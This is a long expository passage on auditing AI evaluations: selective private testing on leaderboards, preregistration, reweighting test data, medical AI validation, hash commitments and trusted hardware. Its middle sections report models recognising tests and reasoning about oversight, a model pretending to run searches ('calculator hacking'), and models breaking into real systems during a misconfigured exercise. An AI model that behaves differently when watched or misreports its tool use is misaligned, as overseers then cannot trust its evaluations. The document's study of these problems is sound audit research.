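The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many private versions before a release. Meta had 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10.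 The public never saw the scores of versions that a company chose not to release.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

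LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added many points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. The simulation is weak evidence anyway, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

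Both sides are partly right. The copies were the same model, so the gap between their scores was noise, but a company benefits from that noise when it picks the highest score. The intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 21 points by chance. More votes reduce the noise, so LMArena's lower figure is plausible for a model with 3,000 votes.

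LMArena's stronger argument is that new votes remove the luck that helped a version score best. Choosing the best of several versions does users no harm if the company releases that version and the final score comes from votes cast afterwards. This works on a website that constantly receives new prompts, but not in an audit with a fixed set of 500 requests, where repeating the test on the same items keeps most of the luck in the score. The auditor would have to score the chosen version on new items or learn how many versions the auditee had tried.

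Another problem with Llama 4 was that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. The leaderboard's operator said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The operator added the public version to the leaderboard and said it would update its rules.

The company, now called Arena, published revised rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on the site. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule goes further than the original promise, which applied only when more than ten versions were in testing at once. Arena also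 keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues had requested.

Arena did not adopt their two main proposals on private testing, which were to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on the number of versions. Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Arena also sells evaluations to developers, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a financial interest in good relations with them. Readers of the leaderboard are now better protected against lucky scores than in early 2025, but they still can't see how many versions a company tried.

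**The number of versions matters less when their scores are correlated.** In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the strength of the correlation. Outsiders can seldom measure that correlation. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 across all the questions pooled, but 0.46 for the combined score that a leaderboard would use.

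Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different leaderboard. Only three of the leads were statistically significant, even with no allowance for hidden versions. Readers can therefore doubt most small leads without knowing about private testing. That information matters for the few leads that look convincing. They suggest that a leaderboard's operator ask developers how many candidates they had and how they fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results. The operator could then publish a curve showing how many hidden versions a lead could withstand, depending on how closely the versions' scores move together.

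When the candidates are public, outsiders can estimate how much luck inflated the winner's score, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?*. The official leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified had task-level results for 173 entries. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the entries each time, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. From this they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leading score of 79.2%. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest figure came from a test with only 50 tasks. The method cannot correct for versions that nobody submitted.

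### Preregistration

An auditee that commits to its choices before it sees any results cannot base them on the results. The formal way to do this is preregistration, a practice that comes from clinical trials. Researchers register their hypotheses, design and analysis on a public site that timestamps them, then follow the plan and report any departures from it (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). For an AI audit, the plan would name the system version, tests, filter rules, settings and number of runs.

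A timestamp proves when somebody filed a plan, but not that they had no results by then. An auditee can run a test, look at the score and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan for models that do not exist yet. On 25 March 2026, the researchers committed to their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and criteria for which future models would count. They then ran the plan on the six eligible models that companies released afterwards. An auditor could do the same by fixing the test before the auditee finishes the version under audit. But if the auditee supplies the requests, it can filter them before the auditor registers anything, so the plan has to include the original pool of requests.

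Few evaluators preregister. The full checklist that Reuel and colleagues compiled includes a public plan, dated before the evaluation was built, with criteria for including and excluding tasks. The field for this plan was blank throughout their website. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that when there is no plan, reviewers should ask how many configurations the researchers tested, and the researchers should disclose their whole search and present the results as exploratory.

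Researchers who have tried preregistration report longer projects and more stress, but on balance they recommend it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Some advocates also want other experts to review the plan first, which would add further delay. That is a serious drawback for an audit that has to finish before a product launch.

It also uses up test data. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating content, limited how often the system could be modified and recorded every failed attempt. Once the researchers had seen the results on their formal test set, they could no longer use that set to improve the system and then present the same set again as independent evidence. A company that updates its assistant every month would need new requests for each confirmatory test, and requests from real users are often the hardest to get.

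A rigid plan can also preserve mistakes. A plan that forbade late removals would have kept the Taiwan suite's faulty exam questions in the score. The usual solution is to allow changes and disclose them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its departures from its plan. An auditor who removes faulty items late can report the score with and without them, so readers can see whether the removal changed the result.

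## Does a provenance record show how far the test is from real use?

An auditee that fixes its test in advance and reports every result can still test the wrong mix of requests. To see how much the mix matters, sort the requests into types, such as open demands for harmful help and vague hints at a problem. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of test items that are of type *s*, and *r*(*s*) the system's success rate on that type. The test score is then

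*T* = Σ *p*(*s*) × *r*(*s*).

Users send the same types in other proportions, *q*(*s*), so the score in deployment is

*D* = Σ *q*(*s*) × *r*(*s*).

A provenance record that counts the items of each type gives *p*, and results broken down by type give *r*. Anyone who also has *q* can calculate *D* by reweighting the results, without running another test. But *q* depends on the users, so a record of where the test items came from does not include it.

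### Reweighting the 500 requests

The record for the invented audit sorts requests by source, but in deployment every request comes from a user. The example therefore assumes that each source resembles one type of user request. The model-written requests resemble those of users who ask openly for something harmful, the benchmark items resemble short textbook questions, and the ten real requests resemble vague or rambling messages. The table applies two assumed deployment mixes of these types to the same results.

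| Type of request | Safe answers | Share of the test | Share in mix A | Share in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 97.1% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Textbook question | 95.7% | 28% | 30% | 20% |
| Vague or rambling | 60.0% | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall share safe** | | **96.0%** | **89.3%** | **70.9%** |

The same 500 answers fit a deployment score of 89% or 71%, depending entirely on what users send.

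Neither figure is precise. Under mix B, each vague request counts 35 times as much as it did in the test (0.70/0.02), so ten answers determine most of the score. If the true rate for vague requests is within its 95% interval of 31% to 83%, the score under mix B is between 51% and 87%. Reweighting corrects the proportions but doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing only ten vague requests.

A test can overrepresent some types of request and still be useful. Suppose 1% of real requests are high-risk, and an auditor makes them half of the test to have enough to study. The system fails on 10% of the high-risk requests and 0.1% of the others. It fails on about 5% of the test, but weighting the two rates by their shares of real requests gives a failure rate in deployment of 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.2%. The auditor has a good estimate for both types and a fair overall figure, provided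 the report gives each type's share of the test and of real requests.

Reweighting does not work for a type that the test left out, because there is no *r*(*s*) to reweight. Suppose 15% of real use consists of long conversations and the test had only single requests. If the other 85% follows mix A, the deployment score could be anywhere from 76% (0.85 × 89.3%) to 91%, depending on the score for long conversations. If the record includes "single requests only", the reader can at least see that such a range exists, but calculating the range requires usage data to establish the 15% share.

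The formula also assumes that the system does as well on a type in use as it did in the test. If its success rate in use is really *r*′(*s*), the full gap is

*D* − *T* = Σ (*q*(*s*) − *p*(*s*)) × *r*(*s*) + Σ *q*(*s*) × (*r*′(*s*) − *r*(*s*)).

Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from the mix, but not the second, which comes from the system doing better or worse on requests that the record puts in the same category. Even small differences in wording can change how well the system does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that an agent can fail at a task because the wording changed. Agents also often got different results when they repeated an identical task. A success rate from one wording and one run is therefore an unreliable estimate of *r*′, even if the type is exactly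 right.

Usage data usually belongs to the auditee or its customers, and a new product has none. Existing rules do little to help. New York makes employers explain how their test data was generated, but not how closely it resembles their applicants. The EU's code only suggests documenting how test conditions differ from real use, as one way to show external validity.

### What each source captures

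| Source of inputs | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real user logs | Users' own wording, and the mix of topics at the time | Rare dangers, new uses, and users whose messages the auditee excluded |
| Expert-written cases | Rare and serious situations, chosen on purpose | How often they arise, and how carelessly people describe them |
| Model-generated scenarios | Many controlled variations, including situations with no logs | Anything the template left out, and the mess of real messages |
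| Exam questions | Firm reference answers, and a comparison with human candidates | Work with missing information, follow-up questions or no single right answer |

Only the logs provide information about *q*, but they aren't the best source for finding rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of tests built from ChatGPT logs, that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. An auditor worried about such a failure needs experts to write cases that might provoke it, but those cases cannot show how common it is.

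### What happened with medical devices

Medicine has more experience than most fields in describing test data, because a diagnostic tool's accuracy depends on which patients it was tested on. The current reporting guideline for diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed with more than 240 researchers and other stakeholders. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist.

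Several of these items would be useful in an AI audit. Researchers who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* state where and when they found the participants, what rules they used to include and exclude them, and whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample. They also state whether the data was collected routinely or for the study. Item 28 covers whether the data represents "the distribution of the target condition" expected among the intended users' patients. This concerns *q*, at least for the disease itself, and few forms for AI tests address it so directly.

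The guideline covers research papers. The public summaries of devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared contain far less. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the agency cleared up to July 2023:

- 81.6% did not give the number of sites in the study
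- 53.3% did not give the sample size
- 95.5% did not describe the participants' demographics.

Later reviews found much the same. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* reports that one review scored 1,012 summaries for transparency and got an average of 3.3 out of 17. The paper adds that evidence missing from a summary may still exist. Reporting of demographics has improved somewhat. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024 had summaries that reported race or ethnicity. For most devices, though, a hospital still couldn't use the public summary to compare the test patients with its own.

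Epic, whose software holds many US hospitals' patient records, also sells models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures with those from outside studies. It used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, which is 0.5 for guessing.

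| Epic model | Sites in Epic's own figures | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The sepsis model is the best-known case. An early outside validation, at the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold in that study, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and raised no alarm for 83% of those without it. Since only 6.6% of patients had sepsis, just 12% of the alarms were right. In a test set where half the patients had sepsis, 66% of the alarms would have been right with the same error rates. A reader who knew the share of sepsis patients in the test set could correct for this difference.

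The fall in AUROC is harder to correct. AUROC does not change merely because a disease is rarer, so the fall must come from different kinds of patients, different habits of recording and treating them, or a different definition of sepsis. This is the second sum in the notation above. AUROC also varied widely between hospitals in the outside studies, from 0.54 to 0.72, so no single number describes performance in real hospitals.

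Buyers could not have told from the number of test sites alone which of these models would disappoint; a hospital had to try the model on its own patients. Testing at three sites is a reason for caution, but the deterioration model was also tested at three, and its performance held up almost exactly. The readmission model was tested at one site and lost only 0.03. Part of the large gap for the end-of-life model may come from the outside studies, two of which covered only cancer patients. In the third, which covered more than 215,000 older adults, its AUROC was 0.82.

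Epic later released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own data, which fits the idea that it matters how close the data is to the place of use. But the new version is also a different kind of model, so local data may not fully explain its performance. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and buyers still need to get most of their evidence locally.

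The same problem occurs outside sepsis prediction. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of tools that look for bleeding in brain scans, found that the sensitivity of commercial systems was 0.077 lower in clinical use than in controlled studies, which means they missed about eight more of every 100 bleeds.

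### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a sepsis model, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. If it can distinguish a test from real use, it may be more careful during the test, or less careful because the test has no real consequences. In either case, *r*′ differs from *r*.

Researchers measure how well a model can tell tests from real use by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. Needham and colleagues published the first systematic study in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and that the best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. For transcripts of agents at work, the best AUROC was 0.95.

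Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that larger models are better at telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using six models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7, so a model's internal activity may reflect that it is being tested even if it never mentions a test.

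Li and colleagues' results need some care because their real transcripts came from public collections, which probably differ from any company's actual traffic. They also asked the models outright, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may not raise the question otherwise. But models do raise it unprompted. Williams and colleagues monitored GPT-5.2's reasoning and found reasoning about how the model was being overseen or scored in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. OpenAI has written that test awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

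The effect on a score could be large. Suppose an assistant responds safely to 97% of the requests it classifies as tests and 90% of the rest, and that it classifies 99% of test items and 5% of real requests as tests. Its test score would be 96.9% and its deployment score 90.4%, even if *p* and *q* were identical. The 97% and 90% are invented, and nobody has dependable general figures for them. The 99% and 5% are close to what Williams and colleagues found when they asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test as an evaluation, but only 5.38% of production conversations.

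### Why "realistic" can mislead

An auditee can honestly describe its inputs as "realistic" even if models easily recognise them as a test. People who use the word are usually thinking of the subject or the task, but models can also respond to everything around the task, including format instructions, file names and the lack of any earlier conversation. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs of this kind, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

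One result from Li and colleagues separates the two meanings by showing that a model can tell where transcripts came from even when the work in them looks genuine. They used GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks modelled on real work. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the GDPval transcripts as tests when asked about their likely motivation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin.

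A test that uses real users' messages may still be recognisable as a test if another model wrote the assistant's earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in judgements of deployment transcripts, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most deployment-like. A provenance record should therefore name the model that wrote the replies as well as the source of the messages.

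An auditor could check more directly whether a test resembles real use by mixing the test items with real conversations, asking a capable model to sort them, and reporting how often it called each kind a test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores beside the results. The figure for real conversations matters too, because GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook users for evaluators when they were casually trying out the model or wanted help with a school assignment.

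### Tests built from production traffic

The obvious remedy is to test with real user messages. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

1. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removed identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.
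3. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the new model's release, they applied the same grading to its real conversations and compared the rates.

This brings *p* close to *q* by construction and makes the test harder to recognise. All three of their awareness measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

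The forecasts were useful but uneven. For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was possible, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed.

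"Real production data" is also a less complete description than it sounds. Williams and colleagues left out

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models
- temporary chats and conversations by employees
- business accounts, and requests that arrived through other companies' software
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- every conversation with an attached file.

They excluded this traffic for privacy and practical reasons, and they say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. An auditee that wrote only "sampled from production" would conceal the exclusions. If a company wanted to know how the model handles its contracts, a test without business accounts or attachments would lack the types of traffic it cared about, and reweighting could not restore them.

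The date of the logs matters as well. Outside auditors seldom have a developer's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The older data still did reasonably well, so an outsider can run a rough version of this test. The difference also gives readers some idea of how much to discount a score when the logs are recorded as two years out of date, although the figures come from one company's chat product.

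### When the inputs are right and the conditions are wrong

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

When the researchers separated the sources of error, they found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between their test setup and the live product, not from the messages. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A provenance record for this test could truthfully have listed the inputs as real, recent and randomly chosen, but a reader who relied on it would have been badly wrong about calculator hacking.

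Agents make the problem worse, because they act on files, databases and websites that change as they work. Testers can rarely run an unreleased agent on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to detect. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a common compromise in tests of customer-service agents. Tools that only look things up could stay live, while tools that change something returned made-up responses in the correct format. The tests caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them, but did not test delays, side effects or the behaviour of the underlying systems.

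Simulations can be made more realistic. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools used in internal coding work. At first, another model that compared a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Few outside auditors could do the same, because it requires a full snapshot of the auditee's code.

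A record of the inputs therefore needs a companion entry on the test conditions: which tools were live, which were simulated, and what the system could reach. Somebody also has to check that entry against the running test. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompts described the cybersecurity exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the Claude models connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. A record copied from the exercise's specification would have wrongly described the models as offline.

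## Can a false or incomplete record be caught?

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The paper that introduced FrontierMath did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problem set. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but did not disclose what OpenAI could see.

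The people who wrote the problems knew little more than the public. In a January 2025 post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contributor recalled that most of them expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Their nondisclosure agreements covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

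Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still being finalised, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

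None of this establishes that OpenAI trained on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. The case involves two faults that call for different checks. The November paper omitted the funder. Someone could have verified every sentence in it and found nothing wrong. To find an omission, a checker needs some independent idea of what is missing, as the contributors had here. The second fault, concerning the holdout set, is closer to a false statement. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu had written in the present tense of a separate set that OpenAI could not access, but a forum user, bruce, warned readers in *bruce's shortform* that the set did not exist yet. Anyone could have tested Besiroglu's statement by asking to see the set.

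Epoch AI has since changed its practice. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, discloses OpenAI's funding and its "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". The page also lists 290 of the 300 original problems and 48 of the 50 in a harder tier as "private", which means only that they are unpublished, since OpenAI can see some of them. In a 2026 test described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a mathematics system solved 23 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

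### What financial auditors have to check

Financial auditors also depend on evidence from the organisation they audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors who use a company's own information must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Applied to the invented audit of 500 requests, the standard's duties would look like this:

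| Duty in a financial audit | Equivalent for the test data |
|---|---|
| Test the accuracy of company information | Check that the ten "real user" requests came from users |
| Test its completeness | Check that there were 2,000 candidates and no more |
| Judge whether it is precise and detailed enough | Ask for the source of every item, not only the totals |
| Find out whether the company altered data it received from outside | Compare the 140 benchmark items with the published versions |
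| Never rely on the company's answers alone | Inspect some of the requests that staff rejected as "unclear" |

The duty concerning outside data is new and applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB softened it in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate test because there is no more than a remote possibility that the company made the data unreliable. An AI auditor could reasonably use the same exception for a benchmark copied straight from its public page, but it would be hard to justify for requests that the auditee filtered itself.

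Financial auditors do not always test data adequately, even though they have long had a duty to do so. In *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), PCAOB staff attributed 17% of the deficiencies they identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles to insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, or of the controls over it. Financial auditors have detailed rules, training and a regulator that inspects their files. AI auditors mostly have none of these, so they would probably do worse at first.

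The international standard, ISA 500, also covers the accuracy and completeness of company information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed an earlier revision with no specific requirement on this, and GTIL (2023), the international body of the accounting network Grant Thornton, objected that audit quality would suffer. The IAASB's new draft, published in August 2026, keeps the requirement. According to the Australian standard-setter's summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, rather than only consider it as they do now, and obtain evidence of its reliability. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

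Under one principle in the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This principle suits provenance records well: an auditee's account of its test data, however detailed, would not count as evidence until an auditor had applied those procedures.

The draft is not yet binding. IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version. The final version would take effect about 18 months after approval and apply only to financial audits. But a regulator or customer could write the same duties into an AI audit contract now.

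### Tracing items to their source

The simplest way to test accuracy is to pick items at random and look for each one in the source the auditee claims for it. That source would be the original entry in the system's logs for a real user's request, or the generating model's saved output, with the prompt and date, for a model-written one.

If a share *f* of the entries is false and the auditor traces *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

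1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of entries are false and an auditor traces 59 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. This formula assumes a very large set. In a set of 500 with 25 false entries, the chance is about 96%, because the auditor never draws the same entry twice. Rarer false entries take much more work to find. If only five of the 500 were false, the auditor would have to trace 225 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

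The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every false entry it traces. If a forged log entry fools the auditor half the time, the chance of catching at least one false entry by tracing 59 items falls from 95% to 78%. The auditor should therefore prefer sources that the auditee does not control, such as a cloud provider's records. AS 1105 similarly treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

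A random sample can also miss a small group that matters. In the invented audit, a sample of 59 would miss all ten user requests 28% of the time. The auditor should trace all ten and sample the rest. Under AS 1105, auditors may select specific items this way but may not project the results from those items to the whole set.

Tracing listed items cannot reveal deleted ones. Even if the auditor traces all 500 listed requests, none will be among the 1,500 that the auditee dropped. A stealthily biased sample would also pass, because every record in it is genuine. Financial auditors ask separately whether the recorded transactions occurred and whether the accounts include all the transactions they should.

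To look for deletions, the auditor has to start at the source and trace requests forwards to the test. Suppose the auditee claims that its test includes every request users sent about a certain topic in one week, and that there were ten. The auditor finds 600 such requests in that week's logs, picks some at random and looks for them in the test set and the list of rejected items. Since 590 are in neither, the first pick has a 98% chance of exposing the gap. If the auditee had hidden only 30 of the 600, the auditor would again need about 59 picks for a 95% chance.

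An auditor can catch an omission only if the record includes a rule for what belonged in the pool. If the auditee wrote "a selection of user requests", a missing request doesn't show that the record is false, because the auditee may never have selected it. With a rule such as "all requests from 3 to 9 March by users who had consented", an unexplained gap contradicts the record.

The difference affects how far a reader can trust a clean record. In the earlier calculation, 80 of the 100 auditees were honest. If each of the 20 dishonest ones falsifies 5% of its entries, tracing 59 items back to their source will catch about 19 of these auditees, and about 99% of the auditees with clean records will be honest. If ten of the 20 instead list only genuine items and hide what they deleted, tracing back will catch none of those ten, and the figure will fall to 88%. An auditor who also traces forwards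 could recover most of that loss if the source logs still exist.

### Fixing the data before the test

An auditee could still change the file after seeing the results. A hash commitment prevents this without revealing the file in advance. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint.

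1. The auditee finishes the file of candidate requests, with the source of each and the rules for filtering them.
2. It adds a long random string to the file, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing them and comparing fingerprints.
3. It computes the fingerprint and lodges it with the auditor, or in a public log that records the time.
4. The auditee filters the requests, and the auditor runs the test.
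5. The auditee gives the auditor the original file and the random string. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one lodged earlier.

If the file's fingerprint matches the published one, the auditor has the file that existed before the test. Publishing the fingerprint reveals none of the requests, and anyone who later receives the file can repeat the comparison.

The auditee can also commit to each item separately. It fingerprints each item together with its own random string, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains, which is the only one it lodges. It can later prove that a particular request was among the 2,000 by handing over the request, its random string and 11 other fingerprints. An auditor can therefore wait until the auditee has committed to the whole record, then pick 59 items at random and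 ask for only those. The auditee cannot alter the record after learning which items the auditor will check.

A commitment does not prove where the requests came from, because a model-written request labelled "real user" still has a valid fingerprint. It also cannot show that the auditee had no results when it made the commitment, just as a timestamp cannot show this in preregistration. If the auditee commits only to the final 500 requests, the fingerprint cannot reveal any earlier filtering.

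An auditee could commit to 20 test sets and later open only the one with the best score. The auditor can prevent this by accepting one commitment per audit, or by requiring the auditee to open them all. Epoch AI would have needed a finished file to fingerprint, so a commitment could have shown whether FrontierMath's holdout set existed in January 2025, but not who had read the other problems.

### Proving the score without showing the items

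A commitment fixes the data, but a reader still has to trust that the auditor ran the test on that data and reported the right score. Two technologies can provide evidence that the auditor did so while keeping the test items, the model or both secret.

Trusted hardware can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area of a processor, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such hardware to build an audit in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor loads the encrypted test program and data, the developer loads the encrypted model, and neither sees what the other supplied. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that binds the result to the fingerprints of the model, program and data. That statement goes into a public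 log.

If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, each reply comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. That would let users detect a switch of versions like the one with Llama 4.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. An audit of 500 requests at 400 tokens each would still cost only about $12 in the enclave, though it would take 30 hours, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the graphics processor.

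Most of that overhead came from running the model on a processor poorly suited to it, and newer graphics processors have protected modes of their own. Estimates of what those modes cost vary with the setup and the measure:

- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that throughput on Nvidia's H100 fell by 4% to 8%.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took about 21% to 30% longer.
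- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with a good configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure the hardware's security or the time needed to produce the signed statements. But all three results suggest that overhead is no longer a serious objection to trusted hardware. The bigger concern is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, which makes results harder to forge, but one broken enclave could then leak the model or the test items.

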